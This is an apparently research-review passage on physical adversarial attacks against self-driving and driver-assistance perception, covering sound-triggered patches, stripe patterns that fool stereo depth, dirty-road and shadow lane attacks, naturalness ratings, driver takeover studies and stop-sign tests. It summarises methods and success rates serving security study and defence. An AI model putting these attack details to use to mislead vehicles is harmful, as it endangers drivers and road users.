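Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture. Sound at certain frequencies, too high for people to hear, can make these sensors report movement when there is none. The camera then corrects for the false movement and blurs its own image. People nearby see the same sharp patch throughout, while the car's software receives a blurred version. The researchers designed the patch to minimise

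$$L_{\text{pos}} + \lambda L_{\text{neg}} + \alpha L_{\text{smooth}} + \beta L_{\text{content}}$$

The first term is small when the patch fools the model under the chosen blur, and the second is small when the patch has no effect without that blur. The content term keeps the patch similar to a reference picture, such as a cartoon character, by comparing the features a network extracts from the two images.

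Zhu and colleagues drove a small test vehicle towards printed patches. In the best 150 consecutive frames of each recording, patches on stop signs hid the sign in 100% of frames on average, and other patches produced a false stop sign in 86.4%. Blur without a patch hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, and ordinary driving rarely triggered the patches, so the effect required both the patch and the blur. Counting only the best five seconds or so of a clip that lasted about ten favours the attacker.

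The range was short because sound weakens as it spreads, with about half as much energy arriving seven metres from the source as at five. In the best 50 frames, the rate for false signs fell from 98% at five metres to 74% at six and 48% at seven. The test vehicle never exceeded 15 km/h, whereas a car at 30 mph (about 48 km/h) covers six metres in less than half a second.

The cameras were smartphones mounted on the vehicle. A car camera without the phones' stabilisation would not respond to the sound in the same way, and shielding or a better electronic filter could protect one that has it. The researchers show examples of the disguised patches but concede that attentive people might still be suspicious and that the equipment for longer distances is noticeable. The trigger helps the attacker choose a victim and avoid routine checks, but it requires bringing equipment close to the car.

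### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some attacks don't need an optimised pattern at all. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, misled stereo cameras with simple repeating patterns. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The distance to that point is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the two lenses and $d$ is how far the point shifts between the pictures.

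Stripes make the matching ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbours. If the stripes are $p$ pixels apart, a shift of $d+p$ or $d-p$ can match almost as well as the true shift $d$. Suppose $fB$ is 120 and a striped object is 10 metres away, so the true shift is 12 pixels. With stripes 4 pixels apart, a match with the wrong neighbour gives a shift of 8 or 16 pixels, so the object appears 15 or 7.5 metres away.

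Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how cameras sample a scene as pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. Small differences between the pictures can make a wrong stripe match better than the right one. People can make the same mistake with repeating wallpaper, but on a road they also judge distance from size, perspective and movement.

The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

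The driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) used a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle. The projection is more noticeable than a striped fence, and bright daylight would wash it out. Stripes already in the scene avoid both problems but give an attacker less control over the error they cause. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says such patterns can also mislead a car by accident, which makes them "a safety problem."

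## Ratings of how natural attacks look

Attack designers often describe their altered cars, signs and posters as natural. Some support this with ratings, some ask people to choose between images, and others calculate how much the altered image differs from the original. These methods can give conflicting results, because an image can be close to the original and still look odd.

### Scores, choices and formulas

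For a mean opinion score, people rate one image at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. The score describes how an image looks on its own, but it depends on the wording of the question and the other images in the session. The average can also hide disagreement, since a 3 may mean everyone chose 3 or half chose 1 and half chose 5.

In a forced choice, people must pick one of two or more images. This reveals small differences but only ranks the images, so the top-ranked one may still look strange. If one of two images is unaltered, people who guess will pick the altered one half the time. *IAP* (2025) also let its 28 participants, who had a background in machine learning, answer that both images looked clean. They identified its patches in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a rival attack. Because they could answer that both looked clean, the 4.2% partly reflects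 how willing they were to guess.

Formulas need no participants. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images, $x$ and $y$, in one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The final score is the average over all windows.

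Suppose the brightness in every window of a street photograph has a standard deviation of 40 levels. An attacker adds a lime-green blotch that covers 2% of the picture and lowers SSIM to 0 there. The whole picture still scores about 0.98. Now suppose light mist instead halves the contrast everywhere without changing the average brightness. With the usual constant $c_2 = 58.5$, the score is $(2\times 800+58.5)/(1600+400+58.5) \approx 0.81$, which is lower than the score with the blotch even though the mist looks ordinary.

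LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. It is more sensitive to texture and shape than a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but it also measures how much an image has changed rather than how odd it looks. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) bases its claim of better stealth on SSIM and LPIPS. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which concerns attacks on robots, adds measures of how sharply the colour changes at a patch's border and how rough the patch is inside. A patch can score well on smoothness and still look out of place, as a plain pink rectangle would.

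### The Physical Attack Naturalness study

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several vehicle attacks on one scale. Its Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset contains 2,688 pictures from the CARLA simulator. They show a car in seven finishes, with two backgrounds, by day and by night, from 32 camera angles and at distances of 5, 8 and 10 metres. Five of the finishes were attacks published between 2019 and 2021 (CAMOU, AdvCam, DAS, UPC and MeshAdv). The other two were ordinary paint and a harmless painted picture.

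The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each person looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each picture, the screen went dark and they rated the picture from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent").

The clean car scored 3.93 on average, and MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, scored 2.77. AdvCam and DAS scored lower, although both had been presented as natural. MeshAdv does not imitate any picture, whereas AdvCam, DAS and UPC were built around images such as a cat or a smiley face.

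MeshAdv, the most natural-looking of the five attacks, was also the second most effective, according to figures in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* by Li, Zhang and colleagues. It lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77% to 38%, while DAS lowered it to 36% and the other three attacks to 41% to 42%. The harmless painted pictures alone lowered accuracy to 67%.

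Individual ratings agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and near 0 when their scores are unrelated, was only 0.22. The researchers then removed the ratings that fitted the rest least well, which raised it to 0.34, as such a step is bound to do. Averages are more dependable than single ratings. If $r$ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings is

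$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 15 ratings per picture and $r = 0.22$, this gives 0.81. Each finish also appeared in 384 pictures, so disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a point.

### Scores that change with the view

Distance, camera angle and light affected the ratings, but the choice between the two backgrounds did not. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. Changing the conditions alone could raise an attack's score by up to 35%. The paper and its supplement label the camera angles inconsistently, so the best-rated angle is unclear.

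UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from certain directions. A team that photographs its own attack and a rival from only one position could therefore get a misleading result without intending to. Li and colleagues propose a standard set of ten views to prevent this. Both camera heights in that set give a steep downward view of the car, which is closer to a drone's view than to a driver's or pedestrian's.

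The choice of picture also affected the ratings. Replacing the original pictures in UPC, AdvCam and DAS with a cat raised their scores by 5% to 8%. In a side study, 28 people made forced choices between ten pictures. Those who judged which picture would look more natural on a car favoured the cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu, while those who judged the pictures alone favoured a flower, a bird and the cat.

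In the eye-tracking data, ratings were lower when people's gaze was more concentrated and when it stayed more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a pattern look more natural by steering people's eyes away from it. The correlation doesn't establish that this would work, because nearby cars fill more of the picture and so draw more of the gaze, and they also received lower ratings. The researchers also discarded 28% of the gaze data, partly because some people had looked at too small an area, and excluding those people could distort a measure of concentration. DAS, which its designers meant to escape human attention, produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

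### How well formulas predict ratings

Li and colleagues compared their participants' scores with automatic measures, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two methods put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS. On 504 photographs of a toy car with printed patterns, it was 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS. The researchers advise against using either measure to judge how natural physical attacks look. They suspect that adversarial patterns disturb the network features that measures like LPIPS rely on.

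They also trained a network on the human ratings and gaze data. It scored 0.75 on new PAN pictures, 0.55 on new types of attack, and 0.43 on the toy-car photographs. It predicts ratings better than SSIM does, but it is less accurate on new attacks and real photographs, where a substitute for human ratings would be most useful.

A larger study of everyday photographs, not driving scenes, found a similar mismatch. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated real and altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The most convincing of six attacks averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same session. A score combining eight automatic measures ranked the attacks in nearly the reverse order, placing the one least convincing to people first.

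Some researchers now use a multimodal model to judge the images. In the same study, GPT-4o recognised 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% and 29% from the two it recognised least often. The 29% was for the attack that people found most convincing, where a check on their judgement would have been most useful. This result is also a reason for caution about the vehicle camouflage that Xie and colleagues optimised with a network trained on GPT-4o's ratings.

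GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may judge better. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a judge based on GPT-5, but only as a sanity check. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) studies logos on clothing, and both people and GPT-6.1 Sol gave its new design the highest average rating among the attacks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model and the people agreed about individual images.

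### Claims without tests

Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 claimed to be natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 ran no experiment to support the claim, and five tested it on people. Such claims became more common, rising from 7 of 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of 26 afterwards. (The supplement gives the first share as 21%, but 7 of 22 is 32%.)

The five human tests used different tasks. In one, people only had to recognise the object. Duan and colleagues asked whether an image looked natural, and the DAS test used a scale from 1 to 10. The other two had people rank patches or pick the most natural one. Later tests vary just as much. Fang and colleagues asked people which edited images they preferred, while *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* asked whether a picture was likely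 in daily life. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) calls a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people say that it blends in. Under that rule, a patch that 70% of the public would say blends in would fail about 62% of the time.

In *How Real Is Real?* (2024), Fazlija and colleagues report that few papers on attacks without a size limit include tests with people, and that none offers statistically significant results. This criticism is too harsh for comparisons between attacks, since AdvCam's lead over patches was far too large to be chance, but it is fairer for claims that an attack looks as ordinary as an unaltered image. To support such a claim, they require evidence that the two average ratings differ by no more than 0.2 points. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss one. None of the six attacks they tested met this requirement.

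### Newer attacks on other scales

The attacks in PAN are now old, and newer designs do not appear to have been rated on the same pictures with the same procedure. The closest to a comparable rating is for a version of DAS that Li and colleagues modified with their own rating network. Eleven people rated it 19% higher than the original. Two later studies also used a five-point scale.

*CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to design vehicle camouflage from descriptions such as "yellow black graffiti". The attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* imitates rust, dirt and peeling paint on road signs.

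| Study | Object | People | Unaltered | Best-rated attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Car | 126 | 3.93 | 2.77 | 1.16 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Car | 45 | 4.68 | 2.84 | 1.84 |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | Road sign | 32 | 4.17 | 3.66 | 0.51 |

Scores from different studies can't be compared directly, because even the ratings for unaltered cars differ by 0.75 points. Within its own study, CNCA scored higher than four older camouflages, which scored between 1.84 and 2.11. The researchers' own test only partly supports their claim that a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength is inevitable. When people ranked five versions of the pattern by naturalness, the second most natural was the strongest attack.

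The worn signs were rated closest to real signs, probably because real signs rust and fade. The statistical test showed only that ratings differed somewhere among the real signs and the three attacks, so it doesn't establish that people found worn and real signs equally natural. Simulated shadows scored only 1.66, although shadows on signs are common. Participants had unlimited time, and the simulated shadows had simpler shapes than real ones. The researchers described how realism fell as damage grew by using SSIM to compare damaged signs with an undamaged one, but this lowers the score for even perfectly realistic rust.

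### Odd is not the same as suspicious

The PAN instructions asked people whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", so an ugly but ordinary car could lose points. Some participants remarked on the weird way Pikachu was attached to the car, but this was a comment about decoration and doesn't suggest that they suspected an attack. An unusual paint job can score 2 and still pass for a joke or an advert, while a false speed limit that looks natural might score 5 and still alarm a driver who knows the road.

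Asking people how altered an image seems biases their ratings. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco and colleagues (2025) asked 127 people this question and mixed in clean images to reduce the bias, but the participants still knew to look for changes.

People in these studies also look at pictures on a screen instead of driving, so they may notice more than a driver who has to watch other traffic. But they don't see how the car behaves, so the studies can't test whether a driver would connect a strange sign with a failure to brake.

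An average rating is also a poor predictor of how long an attack would stay in place, because one worried person can be enough to get it removed. If each passer-by had a 1% chance of reporting a sticker, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report after 200 people would be $1-0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$. Two stickers with the same average rating could have very different chances of being reported, and none of these studies measured that chance.

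## Studies of whether drivers notice and take over

Ratings of naturalness measure how an attack looks in a picture. A supervising driver also has to judge whether the car can handle what lies ahead and act in time. Several teams have asked people to imagine supervising a car, usually while showing them pictures or recorded video, and counted how many said they would take over.

### Stains on the road

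A lane-centring system detects the lane markings in the camera image and steers along a path midway between them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* uses a patch on the road surface that looks like a dirty repair and makes the detected markings bend to one side. Because the software limits how quickly the steering can change, a single bad frame at 45 miles per hour moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work in many frames in a row, and each steering error changes the camera's next view of it. The researchers predicted those views with a simple model of the car's motion and optimised the patch for the whole sequence.

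The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. In 80 scenarios made from footage of real roads, with the patch added digitally, the car left its lane at least 97.5% of the time. A patch of the same size optimised on single frames with expectation over transformation succeeded in 50% of scenarios.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All had driving experience, and 79% had used a lane-centring system. They imagined that such a system was steering, looked at still frames from three seconds to one second before the car would leave its lane, and said for each frame whether they would take over. The researchers presented the study as a survey about road surfaces and did not mention attacks. For comparison, participants also judged a patch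 with no stains.

| Visibility of the stains | Average change in pixel values | Attack success rate | People who would take over at least 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.8% | 97.5% | Under 15% |
| Middle | 3.3% | 100% | Under 15% |
| Highest | 7.1% | 100% | Under 20% |

At the two less visible settings, about as many people would have taken over for the clean patch as for the stained one, so the stains added little to their concern. Even at the highest setting, one second before the car left its lane, fewer than 25% would have taken over. The sample leaned towards drivers who trust the system, because the researchers accepted only people who would not take over on the same road without a patch.

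All the frames came from before the car began to drift, so the study tested whether people would act on the road's appearance alone. The drift took only about 0.9 seconds on average, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, as the researchers assumed, would have to decide to take over about 1.6 seconds before it began.

Real reaction times vary widely around that figure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, with mean takeover times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If a driver responded to the first sign of drift, a takeover time of 0.83 seconds would give them control just before the car crossed the line, while a time of 3.10 seconds would give them control more than two seconds after it crossed.

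A warning from the car may not give the driver much time either. The researchers drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They fed the lane-detection errors from a simulated attack into the software instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. Its collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact, and its automatic brakes never engaged.

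### Seeing a change without expecting trouble

People may see the stains and still trust the car to handle them. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) tested this in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* with 100 car owners in the United States, recruited online. The participants looked at a clean stop sign and one with an adversarial pattern, and at a clean road and one with a dirty road patch. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they could recognise the sign or the lane lines themselves, and that a car's AI system could.

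Participants gave the altered images clearly lower ratings, so they noticed the difference. But their average rating of the AI system's ability was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, even for those images. They doubted the system less on the dirty road than at the altered stop sign.

Each participant then watched an 11-second video of one simulated attack. One group saw the car overshoot a stop sign, and the other saw it drift into an oncoming truck. Both groups said they would want to take over, the second more strongly, probably because its video ended in a crash. Neither group thought an attack was the cause, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants drew on ordinary driving experience, such as with icy or wet roads. Participants answered after seeing the car fail, so their wish to take over doesn't show that they would have acted in time.

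Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of a traffic cone so that neither a self-driving car's camera nor its lidar would detect it. A sticker changes only colours, which lidar barely registers, but a change of shape affects both sensors. In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one. The researchers also 3D-printed a small version of the altered cone. Both sensors failed to detect it in 18 of 20 positions, while they detected an ordinary cone of the same size in 19.

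They then showed 105 people on Mechanical Turk street photographs with one of four cones added: an ordinary cone, the altered cone, or one of two ordinary cones with broken shapes. About 60% accepted the ordinary cone as a valid traffic cone, and about 60% accepted the altered one. Fewer accepted the broken cones. When asked to pick the most abnormal shape, participants chose the altered cone least often.

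The altered cone looked no stranger than a damaged one. The evidence that it looked normal is weaker, because about 40% of participants rejected even the ordinary cone. Cao and colleagues think the added cones didn't quite match the colours and shading of the photographs. If so, this mismatch could have hidden a real difference between the ordinary and altered shapes.

The question also had little to do with whether drivers would take over, since a driver would steer around a broken cone as readily as an intact one. Apollo is software for highly automated cars, which may have no supervising driver. The result is therefore more relevant to passers-by and road crews who might move an odd-looking cone.

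### Changes that appear only on the car's screen

Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the camera feed inside the car so that the software overestimated this distance and the car sped up. In tests with a parked car, the estimate was wrong by 16 metres on average. The road looks unchanged, so a driver could notice the altered pixels only on the driver-assistance screen.

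The researchers therefore had thirty people with driving experience sit in the driver's seat of a parked car and watch recorded motorway videos on the screen. After each video, the participants said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take over. They also answered this question about a still frame from the video, with the altered part enlarged.

| What participants saw | Would take over: video | Would take over: still image |
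|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the feed | Over 75% | Over 75% |
| Optimised changes, two faintest settings | 0% | Under 20% |
| An earlier attack with a physical patch | Not tested | 80% |

The earlier attack used a large printed patch on the back of a truck. The still images allow a fair comparison, and for these 80% would have taken over for the patch and fewer than 20% for the faint changes. In the earlier worked example, an invented gap of 60% against 20% was enough to make a disguised sticker more dangerous than a conspicuous one from the first day. Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that gaps this large can occur.

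But it compares a conspicuous object with nearly invisible noise, so it doesn't show how drivers would react to something visible but ordinary, such as a faded decal. The sample is also small. Even if none of 30 people would take over, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a driver who brakes 2.5 seconds after a warning, an unexpected acceleration, an unsafe gap or an obvious change on the screen. The attack still caused a collision in 82.6% of 1,000 runs when automatic braking was off or relied on the same altered feed, and in 48.7% when automatic braking had its own camera.

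The first of these figures depended on how observant the simulated driver was. By default, the driver noticed an average change of more than 15% in the altered pixels. The attack's success rate fell to 20.4% with a threshold of 1%, and to zero with 0.5%. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also relies on a rule-based driver and lists this among its limitations. Such simulations can show what would happen if drivers noticed a change, but the programmers have to assume how often drivers would notice.

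In a test with a real car, the attack made OpenPilot drive into a mock-up of a car on remote-controlled robots. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. Zhou and colleagues call this too short because it is below 2.5 seconds. But it is within the range of mean takeover times in the systematic review, so some drivers might have started to brake.

### Bright gaps in a shadow

In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, a physical change to the scene steered a real car in a road test, and people judged how such a change looks. None of the other studies here did both. In the attack, which the researchers call a negative shadow, sunlight passes through gaps in a roadside object and forms bright strips inside the object's shadow.

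If the shade lets through a third of the light, a sunlit strip of plain asphalt is three times as bright as the shaded asphalt around it. White paint that reflects three times as much light as asphalt would create the same contrast in full sun. Brightness alone is not enough to tell the two apart, and a long, narrow strip also has the shape of a lane marking.

Lane-detection software often tries to remove shadows first so that they don't hide the real markings. The researchers say this step tends to classify bright areas inside a shadow as unshaded road and leave them unchanged, which preserves the false line.

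To check the role of contrast, the researchers evened out the brightness of the strip in images where the attack had worked. This removed the false line in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the lane detector. The same adjustment to another piece of road removed it in only 2% to 18%. Local contrast therefore clearly matters, although the researchers accept that the test doesn't show that the shadow-removal step is the cause. Only 11% to 20% of the 2,000 variants in this test fooled any given detector.

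The researchers then connected OpenPilot to the CARLA simulator and tried to make a car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road. A single false line failed because the software used the kerb or the real markings instead, but two lines that resembled a complete lane could mislead it. The most effective of three patterns succeeded in 93% of tests across the three situations and five speeds from 10 to 60 miles per hour.

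The researchers ran the physical test on closed ground in a Honda Civic fitted with a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. The system first detected the real lane, then shifted to the false one and steered the car into cardboard barriers. This shows that the attack can work outdoors in sunlight with a moving car, but the researchers describe a single collision and give no success rate. The marked lane was also only 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a normal lane and narrower than the car, which could have made the software more likely to switch to the false lane.

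Such an attack works only in the right sunlight, which the researchers estimated would be available for about 2% to 17% of daylight hours, even with a suitable property beside the road. They based this estimate on five years of solar data for five American locations. They also expect cars with detailed maps to be less vulnerable because they depend less on detecting lane lines.

The defence tests used images in which the attack had fooled a detector. The researchers altered each image and checked whether the false line disappeared.

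| Defence | False lines it removed or prevented |
|---|---|
| Added noise or blurring | Close to 0% |
| Fewer brightness levels | At most 18% |
| JPEG compression at moderate or high quality | Usually under 25% |
| Extreme JPEG compression | 39–45% |
| Tracking the lane across frames | 58.5–68.0% |

Noise and blurring disrupt fine detail, so they have little effect on a broad bright strip. Extreme compression works better but visibly degrades the image, and the researchers expect it to harm ordinary lane-keeping. Tracking uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the lane's position from earlier frames and can reject a sudden jump. Tracking was the best of these defences but still let through about a third or more of the false lines.

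### Could people tell the shadow from ordinary light?

Sixty licensed drivers watched recorded CARLA videos and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. The researchers told them the study was about driving in different weather and excluded anyone who guessed its real purpose. Participants missed the adversarial pattern in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 83.6%, although the simple average of the two rates is 82.5%.

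A high miss rate alone doesn't show that people can't see a pattern, since someone who never pressed the key would miss everything. The control video shows how readily people pressed it when there was nothing to find. On a clear day without the attack, 86% of trials had no alert, so participants raised a false alarm in 14%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

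$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of attacks that people flagged (hits), $F$ is the share of harmless videos that they flagged (false alarms), and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 20% hits and 14% false alarms,

$$d' = z(0.20) - z(0.14) \approx -0.84 + 1.08 = 0.24$$

A sensitivity of 0 means that people cannot tell the video with the attack from the one without it. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.24 would pick the video with the attack about 57% of the time after watching both, compared with 50% by guessing.

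There are two reasons to treat 0.24 as a rough figure. With about 60 responses to each video, the statistical uncertainty runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8. The two rates also cover different lengths of time. A hit counted only if it came while the pattern was visible, but a false alarm could come at any point in the control video. If the pattern was visible for only part of the video, the fair comparison is with the false alarms that people would have raised in an equally long period. Assuming that false alarms were spread evenly over the video, the sensitivity would be higher:

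| Share of the video with the pattern in view | Matching false-alarm rate | $d'$ | Correct choices between two videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14% | 0.24 | 57% |
| Half | 7% | 0.61 | 67% |
| A quarter | 4% | 0.94 | 75% |

The last row would mean that the pattern was noticeably different from ordinary light, even though most participants would still have missed it. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for the wet road, so sensitivity cannot be calculated for that condition. They also state that the study covers only the pattern on the road. It does not cover the object that casts the shadow, whose position on private land could lead an investigator to the owner.

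### How the test conditions affect the results

None of these participants was driving, and the conditions could distort the results in both directions.

| Condition | Studies | Likely effect on noticing or taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had nothing to do except look | All | Overstates it |
| The question mentioned abnormality or taking over | Dirty road, cruise control, shadow | Overstates it |
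| The car moved slowly on an empty road | Shadow | Overstates it |
| Participants could study a still or enlarged image | Dirty road, cone, cruise control | Overstates it |
| The car did not visibly respond to the attack | Dirty road, cone, cruise control, shadow | Understates it |
| Participants used their own screens at home | Dirty road, cone | Understates it |
| Nobody was in danger | All | Could do either |

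The cars in the shadow videos moved at only 5 to 6 miles per hour, so the same stretch of road stayed in view about five or six times as long as it would at 30 miles per hour. Participants also had no other traffic to watch. This gave them an unusually good chance to see the pattern, but most still did not report it. Of the participants, 80% were male and 88% were under 28.

The lack of danger could bias these studies in either direction. Participants may pay less attention than they would in a real car. But they can also say "I would take over" without consequence, whereas a driver on a busy road may hesitate to grab the wheel over a stain.

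The biggest omission in these studies is the car's own behaviour. CARLA's built-in driver controlled the car in the shadow videos, so the false lines probably had no effect on its path. The cruise-control videos showed altered pixels in a recording of normal driving. In a real attack, the driver would feel the car drift or speed up, which could be a much stronger cue than anything on the road. How much this cue helps depends on how long the driver has to react. With the dirty road patch, the car left its lane in under a second, which is too fast for many drivers, but cruise control closes a gap more gradually.

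Differences within a study are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the results being compared were collected under the same conditions. The two fainter dirty patches caused about as much concern as a clean patch, the altered cone looked about as valid as an ordinary one, and the shadow pattern drew only slightly more alerts than a normal road. These comparisons suggest that disguise works against people who judge by appearance alone, but they do not measure how many drivers would recover control once the car misbehaved.

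### Simulator and road studies

A driving simulator can safely test whether drivers notice an attack and take over, because participants have a steering wheel and pedals and the car can respond to the attack. In the closest study from 2025 or 2026, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues used a simulator to test whether explanations from the car help people understand adversarial attacks and take over. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of attack, but they report no takeover rates. They simulated Level 3 driving, so the results may not apply to Level 2 drivers, who have to supervise all the time.

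Other recent simulator studies look at cyberattacks in general. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, found that a training method helped drivers recognise and respond to attacks on automated vehicles. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* reports how attacks affected the trust and perceived safety of 50 people on a simulated robotaxi ride. Neither study measured whether people notice a disguised sign, vehicle or road surface.

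No on-road study from these two years appears to have measured drivers' reactions to a disguised attack. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines takeovers in ordinary traffic, where many Level 2 drivers step in without any request from the car, so there is no signal from which to time their response. The researchers instead measured when the driver first acted relative to the moment the system disengaged. A study of disguised attacks would face the same difficulty, but on a closed track researchers could time responses from the car's first wrong steering or speed command, which the driving software can log.

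## Tests on whole driving systems and production cars

A supervising driver needs to intervene only if an attack changes what the car does. To find out when that happens, researchers have connected attacked models to simulated cars and tested production cars on altered signs.

### Why the car may still stop

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether three well-known published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed signs from each attack and filmed them at distances from 45 to 4 metres, along the path a car would take past a roadside sign. From the videos, they measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car that detected the signs at those rates. Its software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot.

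Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames. However, the car never ran past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in any test where it also stopped for a clean sign. The attacks were weakest at the distances that matter most for braking. Under one attack aimed at YOLOv3, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour has to brake.

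The averages also overstate how well the attacks work. The 71% average comes from YOLOv2, which never detected even the unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond that point, and all five counted as almost complete successes for the attack. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign would score 66%.

The tracker makes the attacker's task harder still. It drops an object only after the detector has missed it in $R$ frames in a row. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability $p$, the chance of missing the next $R$ frames is

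$$p^R$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 53% for $R = 6$ but only 1.5% for $R = 40$. Real misses often come in runs, for example while the car views the sign from one angle, so long gaps are probably more common than this formula predicts. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance band, so it may have underestimated the attacks' effect.

The zero success rate also depends on the car's settings. In another test at 35 miles per hour, one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When the car could brake at only 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system.

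Other parts of a car may correct a camera error, depending on what the attack hides. Lidar and radar can still detect a vehicle in patterned paint, but they help little with a stop sign, whose message is in its colours and lettering. A stored map can show the planner where to expect a stop sign, unless the sign is new or temporary. The planner may also follow rules such as slowing down before every junction. These checks can fail, as when Cao and colleagues altered a traffic cone so that neither camera nor lidar detected it.

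### Attacks designed for an approaching car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for a moving car. Earlier methods had trained on signs of every apparent size equally often. But a sign's width in the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records frames at width $s$ in proportion to $1/s^2$. For example, it records the sign at about 20 pixels wide four times as often as at about 40. The researchers used this distribution in the new attacks, excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop in time, and concentrated on the stretch before that.

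| Detector | Speed | Ran the sign: original attack | Ran the sign: redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

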